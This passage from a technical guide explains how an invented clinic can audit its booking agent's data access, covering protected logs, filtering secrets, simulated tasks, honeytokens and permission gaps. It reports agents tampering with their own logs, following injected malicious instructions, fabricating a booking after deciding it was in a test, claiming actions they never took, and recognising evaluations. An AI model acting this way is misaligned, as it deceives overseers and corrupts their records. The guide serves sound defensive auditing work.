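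Stored records can still be missed when someone tries to read them. Elastic's search language returns at most 1,000 rows unless the user raises the limit, so a result of exactly 1,000 rows is probably incomplete. In Khan and Kumar K S's sessions, 48.1% of the data lay beyond the first two megabytes of a transcript, so a viewer that reads only the first two megabytes would miss it. The clinic also has to keep its earliest records until it has analysed all 30 days, and possibly longer if it has a legal duty to.

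None of these checks is certain to expose an attacker. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that, with their design, an attacker may still steer an agent onto a route that nobody logs, or flood the system with events until it loses some of them.

### Protecting the log from the agent

An agent that can write to its own log can remove evidence of what it read. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* found that most agents keep a simple text log that a malicious add-on or tool can overwrite. In its tests, an attacker who could only send messages to the agent tampered with the log files of three out of four agents.

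Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the log in a separate store that the agent cannot modify. The framework or gateway should write the records, because a model's account of what it read may be wrong. At the clinic, the booking agent's service account should therefore not be able to write to the log store. Sending records there immediately also helps, because a local log can be altered before it is sent. Elastic acknowledges that the log's owner can do this on a Mac.

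Nian and colleagues rank the protection of logs at four levels:

- With no protection, someone can change an entry without detection.
- An append-only log prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries.
- A hash-chained log reveals changes to its entries.
- A signed log lets an outsider verify it without trusting the system that produced it.

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also depends on the one before it:

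hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two pieces of data. If someone edits entry 500, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. Khan and Kumar K S altered one entry in the middle of a log of 42,398 events, and their program detected the change. Checking the whole chain took about a third of a second. The clinic's 45,000 records would take about as long, so checking time is no reason to do without a chain.

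A chain on its own can miss tampering, because anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate all the fingerprints, and removing the last few entries leaves a shorter chain that still looks valid. Saving the latest fingerprint somewhere else at regular intervals makes both kinds of tampering detectable for entries made before the last save, though a chain still can't reveal a read that the system never recorded.

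### Keeping sensitive data out of the log

A detailed log can duplicate the data it was meant to protect. Khan and Kumar K S studied 45 coding sessions that ran from April to October 2026. Sixteen of them contained strings that looked like passwords, keys or other credentials. These strings appeared in 1,326 of 102,233 records, or about 1.3%.

| Where the strings appeared | Records |
|---|---|
| The agent's messages | 654 |
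| Arguments passed to tools | 628 |
| The developer's prompts | 44 |

The developer seldom typed a credential, but the agent repeated credentials in its messages and passed them into commands. Many of the 1,326 records may be false alarms, because the search matched anything that looked like a password setting. A stricter search for known formats found 208 matches, from only five different tokens in 11 sessions. Still, anyone who could read those transcripts might have been able to use the tokens. The researchers say the affected credentials need replacing before anyone shares the transcripts more widely.

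Their remedy is to filter each event before storing it. The filter keeps only approved fields for each type of event, and by default these exclude messages, commands and tool output. It then replaces any credentials it finds in the remaining text with a placeholder. This is safer than cleaning the log later, because a secret that never enters the log can't leak from it or from its backups.

The filtered log contained no matches, mainly because removing all content left little text in which a credential could appear. The study covers only one developer's computer, so the proportions may be quite different elsewhere.

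Elastic's script omits file contents and prompts, but it stores full command lines, which can easily contain passwords. If the clinic removed all arguments and results, however, it could no longer tell which data the agent had read. It can mostly avoid both problems by storing the data class and the number of records instead of the values. An entry such as "Laboratory results, 4 records" is enough to establish which permission the agent used.

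The clinic also needs to know whether several reads concern the same patient. Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing fixed identifiers with keyed hashes, which an attacker can't reproduce without a secret key. An ordinary hash would not hide a patient's number well, because the clinic has only 20,000 patients and an attacker who knew the numbering format could hash every possible number and compare the results. If an investigator will need the full text, Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping it in a separate store that is encrypted or has restricted access.

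Even a filtered log reveals a lot about patients and staff. Elastic restricted its detailed records to the small team that runs the system and told employees beforehand what it would collect. In Google Cloud, reading data-access logs requires a special role that even people who can edit a project don't receive automatically.

The same restriction should apply to the agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* tested four agents and found that a person with access to any one of them could obtain data from other users' sessions. If the clinic's agent can read its own log, a patient might persuade it to disclose what other patients asked for. The inventory should therefore include the log store, and the agent's account should not have permission to read it.

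## Running simulated tasks to see what the agent reaches for

In the invented example, the clinic's 30-day log shows the agent using 14 of its 50 permission units. In that time no doctor fell ill, flu season had not begun and the database never went down. To find out what the agent reads when these things happen, the clinic runs a simulated workload on a copy of the agent.

### Choosing the tasks

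Most of the tasks can come from the log, but a random sample would be mostly simple bookings. If one request in 1,000 is of a particular kind, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing none. The clinic should instead pick at least two logged tasks for each of the 14 units and replace the patients' details with invented ones. These tasks also test the simulation. If the agent read insurance details for a task in service but never does for the same task in simulation, the simulation probably differs from the live system.

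The agent's owner and the reception staff can supply cases that the log lacks:

- rare requests, such as a daughter asking about her father's appointment;
- seasonal work, such as flu vaccinations every October;
- failures, such as a misspelled name, a doctor's sudden absence or a database that doesn't respond.

Failures are especially useful because an agent whose first lookup fails has a reason to try another route to the data.

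The investigator can also work backwards from the inventory, asking what request might lead the agent to use each permission unit. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, automated a similar method for agent skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code. One skill they found claimed to track a user's periods of concentrated work and draw a chart of them. It also told the agent to send the report to an outside account on Telegram, a messaging service, along with the computer's network settings and traces of its command history. SkillScope looks for such excesses in five steps:

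1. It maps the actions in the skill's instructions and code, and the order in which they can occur.
2. A language model picks out actions that may not fit the skill's stated purpose.
3. For each path that leads to a suspect action, a model writes a user request. If the request needs files, the model also creates simple synthetic ones, such as a small code repository.
4. The program runs each request twice, once with the suspect action and once without it.
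5. A model judges whether the request authorised the action, and whether the second run still achieved what the user wanted.

SkillScope counts an action as excessive if the user's request didn't authorise it or the task succeeded without it.

The generated requests triggered 249 of 261 paths. The researchers also tested SkillScope on 200 skills that people had labelled, half of which had excess privileges. It found 95 of those 100 and wrongly flagged six of the other 100. When the researchers generated requests from each skill's description alone, SkillScope found only 76. An investigator who writes scenarios from a description of the agent's job would probably also miss some of its access.

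Wu and colleagues examined 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and confirmed excess privileges in 6,590 (9.6%). That rate doesn't measure how often users run into the problem, because SkillScope only generates requests that lead to a suspect action. The researchers acknowledge that agents vary from run to run, which can distort the comparison between the two runs. They also acknowledge that their synthetic files may be too simple for skills that depend on complex outside services.

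### Who plays the patient

A booking often takes several messages, so the simulation needs some way to answer the agent's questions.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replay a recorded conversation | The request is real | The patient's replies stay the same even if the agent asks something new |
| Write the whole scenario by hand | It can cover events that haven't happened yet | It covers only what somebody thought of |
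| Let a model play the patient | It can answer any question | Its answers may not resemble a patient's |

Replay is the most realistic of the three. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives a new model the opening of a real conversation, with identifying details removed, and lets it continue. Models tested this way suspected a test about as often as they did in ordinary use. Whenever the clinic changes the agent's model, it could use this method to run last month's requests on the new one.

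In *AgentAssay*, a report on his own testing software, Bhardwaj (2026) points out that some analysis doesn't require running the agent. Stored records are enough to identify which tools it has called, without further model use. But they can't show what the agent would do next time.

Language models tend to be undemanding when they play the user in a simulated task. *τ-bench* is a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent has to follow a company's rules. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 models playing the customer in these tasks with 451 real people, and found that the models created an "easy mode" in which agents succeeded more often than they did with real people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success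 rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer, and the agent failed in different ways with simulated customers than with real ones.

A helpful simulated user can hide what the agent would normally read. If a simulated patient volunteers a date of birth and an appointment number, the agent has less reason to search for them.

The Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes ran into a related problem in a joint test in 2026. Baek, Noh and colleagues report in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that the model playing the user sometimes invented details or claimed that the system already held information the agent had asked for. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user began to act as a second assistant. Giving the model more facts about the scenario and telling it to keep to them mostly stopped the inventions. The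 clinic could give its simulated patient a short list of facts and tell it to reveal each one only when asked.

### Copying the live system

The test agent needs the same model, instructions and tools as the live one, including tools the task doesn't require. If the simulation offered only the necessary tools, it couldn't show whether the agent would choose an over-privileged one, as agents often did in the 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues cite.

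The test account also needs the same permissions as the live one, including inherited ones such as the clinic agent's access to laboratory results. Someone who created it from the settings page alone might leave that access out, and the agent's attempts to read the results would fail. The test account's credentials must not work on the live system.

An investigator can run the real tools or emulate them. An emulated tool is a program, sometimes a language model, that returns plausible responses without carrying out the requested action. *ParaAgent* (2026) trains agents on emulated tools rather than live services, which it describes as costly, unstable and a risk to privacy. Its emulator can also produce network failures and rate limits (refusals after too many requests) on demand, which makes it convenient for testing failures.

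An emulated tool can also differ most from the real one in its errors. *MCP-Persona* (2026) checked emulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, against 50 recorded interactions, half of which had failed. Tools built from documentation alone gave generic error messages instead of the server's specific ones. This matters because an agent chooses its next step partly based on the error. For example, an agent might go to a second record if it reads that a patient's record has moved, but might only try again if it reads "request failed".

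*Gecko* (2026) measured how emulating tools affects a model's ability to judge, from a record of an agent's work, whether the agent completed its task. The model recognised 96.7% of successes when the agent used real tools and 91.3% when it used emulated ones. It recognised 87.5% of failures in both cases. The loss is modest, but the experiment doesn't show whether emulation changes what an agent reads.

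Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) used real tools in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*. Their test system, GrantBox, runs ten MCP servers with 122 tools for managing cloud services, databases, email and files. The servers run inside an isolated container that the researchers can quickly restore, and a logger records the servers' requests to outside services.

To create ordinary requests, GrantBox picks two to five servers at random. A model then writes a plausible request for that combination and lists the tools the request should require. The 100 requests called for an average of 5.67 tools each and included 96 different tool combinations. Zhang and colleagues then added malicious instructions to these tasks, and all four models they tested usually followed those instructions.

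The list of expected tools would be useful for mapping access, since an investigator could look into any call to a tool not on the list. But the researchers don't report how often agents made such calls on ordinary requests. Random combinations may also produce tasks that few users would ask for. Real tools can also require real services. For example, one of the ten servers needs cloud infrastructure from Alibaba.

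The clinic would do best to run its own tools on a copy of the database and emulate only those that act on the outside world, such as the one that texts patients. Baek and colleagues ran most services locally but connected their agents to a real workspace on the messaging service Slack, where actual users could see the agents' posts.

### Synthetic records and planted ones

Synthetic records are often too clean. If every name is unique and every phone number is current, the agent finds what it needs on the first search and has no reason to look further. The clinic's copy should include duplicate records, missing numbers, two patients with the same name and medical details typed into the wrong field. Baek and colleagues also left unrelated files and old records in their environments so that the agent, rather than the person who built the test, would decide what to read.

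The clinic should also plant records that no task needs. Security staff have long used such decoys, called honeytokens, to catch intruders. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits the idea to Spitzner, who described four kinds: fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open one, so the clinic should investigate any access.

Two kinds of planted record would help the clinic. One is the record of a patient whom no scenario mentions, so any read of it means the agent or its tools looked beyond the patients in the task. The other is irrelevant data about a patient who appears in a scenario, such as a laboratory result in the file of someone who only wants to move an appointment. Each planted record contains a unique code.

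Some decoy documents contact a server when opened. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) warns that this fails when a service strips out active content, as typically happens before a document reaches a language model. The clinic can search its logs for the codes instead. It should record the simulation at the same two points as the live system, the agent framework and the database, so the results are comparable. Because all the patients are invented, it can also store the full contents of each read, which would be too sensitive with real patients. If a code appears in the database log but not in the framework log, the tool read the record without passing it to the model.

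A planted record has to look ordinary, because an agent may avoid a patient called "Test Patient". It must also not appear in the results of legitimate searches. If the planted patient has an appointment on Tuesday, a legitimate request for Tuesday's schedule will return her name.

### How many runs each task needs

Suppose that the agent reads a certain class of data in 10% of runs of a task. One run has a 90% chance of missing it. If the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all miss it is 0.9ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the read at least once, this has to be no more than 5%:

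0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4

The clinic therefore needs 29 runs. Ten runs would give only a 65% chance. Rarer reads require many more:

| Share of runs in which the read occurs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The 95% applies to one class of data at a time. If the agent can access four classes during a task, each independently in 10% of runs, 29 runs have only an 82% chance of revealing all four. The clinic would need 42 runs to raise that to 95%.

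For the runs to be independent, the clinic has to reset the database and clear the agent's memory after each one. It should also vary the wording, because 29 runs of the same message show only how the agent responds to that message.

Running each of the 40 scenarios 29 times takes 1,160 runs. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex task costs $5 to $15 with a leading model, which would put the total between $5,800 and $17,400. His own 7,605 experimental runs cost $227, or about three cents each. The clinic's tasks are short, so each run would probably cost closer to three cents than to $5.

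Bhardwaj also suggests adjusting the number of runs to how much the agent's behaviour varies, with fewer runs for stable tasks. That saves money, but it is risky here. A task with a 10% chance of an unexpected read on each run has a 59% chance of looking stable over the first five runs.

### Measuring coverage

Tool coverage is the fraction of available tools that the agent called during the tests. The clinic can likewise calculate the fraction of data classes in its inventory that the agent accessed.

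A low score is ambiguous because the agent may have had no reason to use the missing tools. It helps to also measure the share of permission units that at least one scenario gives the agent a plausible reason to use. Suppose the clinic's scenarios do so for 38 of the 50 units. The other 12 remain untested, so it means very little that the agent didn't use them in simulation.

Tests written by the developers of agent frameworks are no substitute for simulated tasks. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined the points at which these frameworks decide what to do with a model's output. Code for handling tool calls had the highest rate of full coverage among the functions it compared, but the existing tests tried every outcome at only 63 of that code's 165 decision points and never reached 64 of them.

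Bhardwaj also proposes estimating how many routes through a task the tests have not yet revealed. He borrows a formula called Chao1 from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species they have missed:

estimated total = d + f₁² / (2f₂)

Here d is the number of different routes observed, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. Suppose the clinic's agent uses 40 different sequences of tools, 12 of them once and six of them twice. The estimated total is 40 + 144/12 = 52, so the tests have revealed about 77% of the sequences. Many one-off sequences suggest that further runs would reveal new ones.

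But the estimate only covers routes that the existing scenarios could produce, so it misses any that would arise only from requests nobody thought to write. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), which audited safety tests for agents, concludes that larger test sets come closer to full coverage but can't reach it in practice.

### The same scenarios in two environments

The Singapore and Korea test shows how much the results can depend on the environment. Its 12 scenarios were ordinary jobs such as processing a refund, booking a flight or writing help articles, with no attacker involved. Each gave the agent access to sensitive information. In one, the agent had to send a partner company a summary of a meeting, and the notes also covered whether to sue that company.

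Each institute developed six scenarios, and both ran all 12 in environments they had built separately. They tested the same three unnamed models and ran each scenario ten times per model, for a total of 720 runs. Another model played the user and judged every run against specific criteria, some for correctness and others for safe handling of data. The table gives the percentage of runs that met all the criteria.

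| Model | Singapore's scenarios, run in Singapore | Singapore's scenarios, run in Korea | Korea's scenarios, run in Singapore | Korea's scenarios, run in Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7 | 15.0 | 21.4 | 20.0 |
| B | 58.3 | 35.0 | 36.4 | 31.7 |
| C | 23.3 | 26.7 | 19.2 | 18.3 |

Most of the scores are close, but Model B did much better on Singapore's scenarios in Singapore's environment than in Korea's. An organisation that tests its agent in only one environment can't tell how much its set-up affected the result.

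An agent could complete a task correctly and still handle data unsafely. In one of Singapore's scenarios, a pushy customer with a delayed order asked for details about the supplier. In Singapore's runs, Models A and C met every correctness criterion, but none of their runs was fully safe.

An agent that never writes an email can't leak anything in it, so the institutes excluded a safety criterion if the agent failed before reaching the relevant step. This happened for 19.1% of the safety criteria when Model C attempted Korea's scenarios in Korea. The judging model didn't always apply the rule. One agent read only the titles of a set of reports, and the judge credited it with protecting secrets in text it had never opened, though a human reviewer disagreed. The clinic should likewise exclude any of its 29 runs that end before the agent has a reason to read the data in question.

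Agents sometimes claimed to have sent a message or removed sensitive details when they had made no tool call to do so, which is another reason to rely on the log.

The percentages do not measure unnecessary reading. In the two scenarios that Baek and colleagues describe in full, every safety criterion concerns what the agent sent or whom it invited. An agent could read far more than it needed and still pass, as long as it did not share the information.

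### When the agent recognises a test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may not behave as it does in deployment. This was rare in the joint test and appeared only in the flight-booking scenario. In one run, the booking site wouldn't open, so the agent decided it was in a test environment and made up the reservation. A log of that run would show fewer reads than a real booking requires.

Models may recognize a simulated test without saying so. Ahlqvist and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, showed models pairs of transcripts, one from a simulated safety test and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the test about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it in 10% of comparisons, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 14%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 2% and GPT-5.5 in 1%.

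The researchers then ran coding tests inside the software that developers use with each model. Sonnet 4.6 picked the test in 21% of comparisons, up from 9% in the same tests without that software, but Opus 4.8 rose only from 2% to 3%. A clear gap remained even when the tests began with the opening message of a real coding session.

These figures probably overstate the problem for the clinic. A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted while it works. The tests also used another model to invent the tools' responses, whereas the clinic's tools would return real results from a synthetic database. The clinic can make its simulation harder to recognise by using plausible dates and keeping words such as "test" out of file paths and server names.

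The clinic can also check directly whether the agent behaves differently in simulation. The tasks taken from the log have already run in service, so the clinic can compare how often the agent reads each class of data in the two settings. If the agent opened insurance details for 60% of a certain kind of booking in service but only 20% in simulation, the clinic shouldn't trust the simulation until it has found out why.

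### What the simulation adds at the clinic

The clinic runs 40 scenarios 29 times each. The tasks taken from the log lead the agent to the same 14 permission units as in service. The other scenarios add four more:

| New permission unit | Scenario | Runs in which the agent used it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel all of a doctor's appointments for a day | A receptionist reports that a doctor is ill | 29 of 29 |
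| Read a patient's vaccination record | A patient asks for a flu vaccination | 21 of 29 |
| Read a patient's family contacts | A daughter asks about her father's appointment | 8 of 29 |
| Search all patients' contact details | A patient writes from a new phone number and misspells her name | 3 of 29 |

The last search also returned the planted patient, who isn't mentioned in any scenario. The clinic will revisit the misspelled name when it looks for leftover debugging tools.

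A single run of that scenario would probably have missed the search, and a month of real requests could have missed it too. If such a message arrives once in 3,000 tasks, the clinic would expect three in 30 days. The agent searches all patients in about 10% of these cases, so there is a 73% chance that none of the three would have triggered the search. Across real requests and simulations, the agent used 18 of its 50 permission units.

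## Comparing granted access with used access

The clinic can now compare its inventory with what the agent did. The inventory lists 50 permission units, and the agent used 14 of them during 30 days of service. The share that looks unused is:

(50 − 14) / 50 = 72%

In simulation the agent used the same 14 units and four more, which lowers the share:

(50 − 18) / 50 = 64%

The second figure is the better one to act on. If the clinic had relied on the log alone, it might have removed the agent's permission to cancel all of a doctor's appointments for a day, which it used in simulation.

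The 32 unused units include the 12 that no scenario tested. The agent had a plausible reason to use the other 20 but didn't, so the clinic knows more about those. The clinic should write scenarios for the 12 untested units before deciding what to do with them.

Both percentages also depend on the inventory. A list copied from the configuration page would have left out the permissions that no tool offers. The agent seldom uses those permissions, so the gap between granted and used access would have looked smaller than it is.

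The share of access that the clinic can safely remove may be higher or lower than 64%, because the agent may need some of the unused units later and may not need everything it uses.

### Why a plain count misleads

The percentage depends on how the clinic divides access into units. If it replaced "export the full patient list" with a separate unit for each of the list's 15 fields, the account would have 64 units, 46 of them unused. The gap would rise from 64% to 72% without any change in what the agent could do.

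The same thing happens on a larger scale with cloud permissions. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) examined 789 open-source applications made of serverless functions, which are small programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. On average, an application held 418.75 permissions and required 1.55, but only 47.7% of the applications had any excess permissions. Wildcards account for much of the average. A wildcard is a single entry that grants every operation matching a pattern. One wildcard for Amazon's file-storage service grants 106 operations, so a developer's single careless decision to use it adds 106 permissions to the count.

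A plain count also ignores how many records each permission covers. The *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) from Oso, which sells access controls, therefore uses two measures. Permission usage depends only on whether someone used a permission at all, so a worker who is allowed to read 1,000 documents and opens one has used 100% of that permission. Resource access is the share of records that people opened, so it is 2% if staff open 10 of 500 sales records.

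Suppose the clinic's agent opened the appointments of 6,000 of the 20,000 patients in 30 days. The permission "Read one named patient's appointments" counts as used, although the agent used it for only 30% of patients. The clinic can't remove access to the other 70% in advance, because any of those patients may write in tomorrow. But it could limit each task to the records of the patient who sent the message.

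To allow for both sensitivity and the number of records, the clinic can give each unit u a weight:

w(u) = s(u) × r(u)

Here, s is a score for the sensitivity of the data, and r is a score for the number of records one call can reach. The weighted gap is the total weight of the unused units divided by the total weight of all granted units.

The clinic sets s at 1 for ordinary data, 2 for personal data and 4 for health data. It sets r at 1 for a single record, 2 for a day's list of about 20 patients and 5 for all 20,000 patients, so r rises by roughly one for each tenfold increase in records. The counts below, like the rest of the example, are invented.

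| Permission units | Weight of each | Granted | Used | Unused | Total unused weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data, such as opening hours | 1 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Personal data, one patient | 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Personal data, all patients | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 40 |
| Health data, one patient | 4 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 32 |
| Health data, one day's patients | 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| Health data, all patients | 20 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 120 |
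| Total | | 50 | 18 | 32 | 226 |

The 50 units have a total weight of 282, so the weighted gap is 226/282, or 80%. It is higher than the unweighted 64% because the agent mostly works on one patient at a time and leaves the bulk permissions unused. The clinic could start with the six units that cover all patients' health data, which make up only 19% of the unused units but 53% of the unused weight.

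The scale for r is deliberately compressed. If the clinic multiplied by the actual number of records, the weighted gap would be 94%, and the 39 units that don't cover all patients would barely affect it.

The score also depends on how much a single call can reach. An agent that may look up any one patient could in principle look up all 20,000, but it would have to make 20,000 calls, which would give the clinic a chance to notice.

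These scores are judgements, and another investigator might reasonably choose different ones. They are more useful for deciding which permissions to examine first than for comparing one organisation's agent with another's. They also don't distinguish between reading a record and deleting it. Oso advises companies to restrict permissions to modify, delete and export before read-only access, and the clinic could add a third score for the type of action a permission allows.

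### What silence in the log proves

The log contains no use of 36 units. How much that proves depends on how many tasks it covers. If the tasks are independent, the calculation that set the number of simulated runs also works in reverse. The clinic knows the number of tasks and solves for p, the highest rate of use that would still leave a 5% chance of an empty log:

(1 − p)^9,000 = 0.05

p ≈ −ln 0.05 / 9,000 ≈ 3 / 9,000 = 1 / 3,000

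If a unit goes unused in n tasks, the 95% upper limit on its rate of use is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. So if a log of 9,000 tasks shows no use of a unit, the agent might still need it as often as once in 3,000 tasks. At 300 tasks a day, that is once every ten days. If the clinic removed the unit because of the log, a patient's request could fail within two weeks.

This limit applies to one unit chosen in advance. A limit that holds for all 36 silent units at once has to be looser. A cautious way to calculate it is to divide the 5% by 36:

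−ln(0.05 / 36) / 9,000 ≈ 1 / 1,370

On that basis, the clinic can only rule out use more often than about once every four and a half days for the whole group.

By the same rule, the clinic can rule out use at a given interval after about three times that interval passes without a use. A 90-day log with no uses can rule out anything that happens more often than about once a month. Ruling out a yearly need would take three years, and by then the agent would probably be running on a different model with different tools.

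If a unit stayed unused in all 29 simulated runs of a scenario, the limit is only about 10%. But that limit applies to requests that give the agent a reason to use the unit, and the log may contain no such requests.

### Tasks that follow the calendar

The rule of three assumes that every task has the same chance of using the unit, which isn't true of seasonal work. Suppose 930 of the clinic's October requests, a tenth of the month's total, are for flu vaccinations. Over a year of 109,500 tasks, that is one task in 118. A 30-day log would contain about 76 of these requests if they were spread evenly over the year, but a log from July contains none.

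An investigator applying the rule to the July log would conclude that the agent needs the vaccination record in at most one task in 3,000. The true rate over the year is about 25 times higher. For seasonal work, the clinic has observed one month rather than 9,000 independent tasks, so collecting more tasks in July would not help.

The clinic should instead list the dates when its work changes, such as the start of flu season or the annual renewal of insurance policies. It can then look at records from those dates or write scenarios for them, as it did for vaccinations.

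Irregular events also come in clusters. When a doctor falls ill, the clinic may receive dozens of related requests in one day and then none for months. The number of days in the log is therefore a better guide to how well it covers such events than the number of tasks.

### How soon the agent will use something new

The clinic can also use the units that appear in exactly one task to estimate how likely further logging is to reveal units the agent hasn't used in service before.

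To see why, take each of the 9,000 tasks in turn and imagine that it had come last. It would have added a new unit to the list only if it used one that no other task had used. In the clinic's log, two units appear in exactly one task each, and they appear in different tasks. So two of the 9,000 tasks would have added something new, and the estimated chance that the next task will do so is:

2 / 9,000 = 1 / 4,500

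This is the Good–Turing estimate. At 300 tasks a day, it implies a new unit every 15 days, or about two in the next month, so the clinic would be unwise to treat its list of 14 as complete. If every unit on the list had appeared in dozens of tasks, another month of similar work would probably reveal few new ones.

The estimate is rough because it depends on a count of only two, which is compatible with rates anywhere from about one in 1,250 tasks to one in 37,000. It also doesn't identify which units will turn up. Like the rule of three, it is unreliable for seasonal work, since you can't predict from a July log what the agent will need in October.

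### Learning permissions from logs

Researchers compared granted with used access for people's cloud accounts before companies widely deployed AI agents. The general method, called policy mining, is to record what an account does and derive permissions from the record. *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services* (Sanders and Yue, 2018) defines the problem as balancing over-privilege against under-privilege. Over-privilege creates a security risk by granting access an account doesn't need, while under-privilege withholds access it needs and takes someone time to correct. Sanders and Yue tested three algorithms on 5.2 million log entries from Amazon Web Services (AWS).

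The simplest approach is to grant exactly what the account used during the observation window. The length of the window determines the balance between the two errors. The table shows the probability that the clinic's log would capture a rarely used unit, assuming the tasks are independent.

| Observation window | Unit used once in 3,000 tasks | Unit used once in 30,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 50% | 7% |
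| 30 days | 95% | 26% |
| 60 days | 99.8% | 45% |
| 120 days | More than 99.9% | 70% |

A longer window prevents more failures, but it also captures more access that the clinic would rather not allow. When a patient misspelled her name, the agent sometimes searched all patients' contact details. This search would occur about once in 30,000 tasks. A policy based on 120 days of logs would probably include it, and every later version of the agent would then be allowed to search everyone's details. The policy would also permit access that the agent had used only once by mistake, or had needed for a service that the clinic no longer offered.

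*Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies* (Sanders and Yue, 2019) measured this trade-off on 4.7 million log events from 38 people at a software company. The logs covered 16 months in which the company's policy allowed users to do everything. In an average month at either end of that period, an active user performed about 65 different operations. Over the full 16 months, the average was 168. One month of logs would therefore have missed much of what people eventually did, although some of the difference may come from changes in staff and their jobs.

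Their algorithm derived rules from an observation period and then tested them on the period that followed. They scored each policy with two rates:

TPR = TP / (TP + FN)

FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

TP is the number of later requests the policy would have allowed, and FN is the number it would have refused. FP is the number of permissions the policy granted but nobody used in the later period, and TN is the number it withheld and nobody used. A perfect policy has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.

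Sanders and Yue tried windows of 7, 15, 30, 45 and 60 days. Longer windows generally raised both rates, although the effect was small with their algorithm. A 30-day window had the best combined score, but all five windows scored between 0.996 and 0.999, where 1 is perfect. The method mattered more than the window length. With 30 days of logs, their algorithm correctly granted more access than the simple approach did with 120 days, because it could generalise from patterns in the log instead of copying the logged operations.

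These reassuring scores can hide errors that would matter to the clinic. TPR is calculated over all requests, so rarely used permissions barely affect it. If the clinic removed a permission that the agent needs three times a month, it would block three of about 45,000 tool calls, and the TPR would still exceed 99.99%. FPR has a similar weakness because its denominator is so large. The smaller of the two sets that Sanders and Yue used had 510 million possible combinations of user, operation and circumstances, so an FPR of 1% would leave roughly five million unnecessary combinations allowed.

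Their algorithm includes a setting for how much over-privilege counts relative to under-privilege. The clinic can do the same with its weights. It might remove an unused permission to read all patients' health data, even if there is a small chance that a task will fail, but keep an unused permission to read the opening hours.

It is unclear how well the results carry over to agents. Sanders and Yue left out software accounts because their behaviour was "very consistent", so accurate policies were easy to derive directly from the logs. An AI agent has a software account, but Yagubyan's tests showed that an agent may act differently when it repeats a task. An investigator who treats an agent's log like an ordinary program's may therefore trust the log too much.

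In their patent application *Assigning Privileges In An Access Control System*, Sanders and Yue (2020) also suggest a way to handle predictable changes in work. They noticed that people used different permissions on weekdays and at weekends, so they proposed a separate model for each. A ten-day window contains only two to four weekend days, so one version of their method goes further back through the log until it has ten weekend days. The clinic could do the same with previous flu seasons if the agent was already running then and the clinic kept its logs.

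### What current cloud tools do

Commercial tools now automate much of this comparison. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) describes IAM Access Analyzer, an AWS tool that shows when an account last used its permissions and can draft a narrower policy from recent activity. The paper warns that the draft "might be too strict" and suggests loosening it by hand.

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* now advises companies to use Access Analyzer on their agents' accounts as well, with each account's activity log as evidence, and to check for unused access every quarter. It also warns against granting more permissions whenever an agent gets an access error without first checking whether the attempt was legitimate. Permissions granted this way tend to accumulate because nobody revokes them.

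Palo Alto Networks' *Achieve the principle of least privilege access* describes a similar product the company sells. An administrator selects an account and a time period, and the software marks which permissions to keep and which to remove. It can write the resulting policy for AWS, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud.

These tools save a great deal of work, but the administrator still has to decide whether the observation period was long enough. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, a paper on AWS permissions, assumes that a policy should allow no more than the application did during that period, which might be 90 days. By the rule of three, 90 days without a use can't rule out a need that arises once every two months. An administrator who knows of such a need has to add the permission back.

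The tools are also limited by what the cloud provider logs, which may not include individual reads inside the clinic's database. The clinic has to compare granted with used access for those reads itself, using its joined log.

### How large the gap is in practice

The largest set of figures on unused permissions covers human workers rather than AI agents. Oso and Cyera, which both sell products for controlling access to data, analysed 3.6 billion application permissions belonging to 2.4 million workers. The workers used 4% of those permissions in 90 days. They opened 9% of the sensitive records they could reach.

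Much of the unused access seems to belong to people who hardly use the software. In most applications, only 4% of workers did anything during the 90 days. Even those workers used only 17% of their permissions, leaving 83% unused. For a company estimating how much access a busy employee leaves unused, the 17% figure is more useful than the 4%.

Oso acknowledges that the sample represents only companies that had already bought tools to manage access. Companies that pay less attention to security may have larger gaps, though the data can't confirm that.

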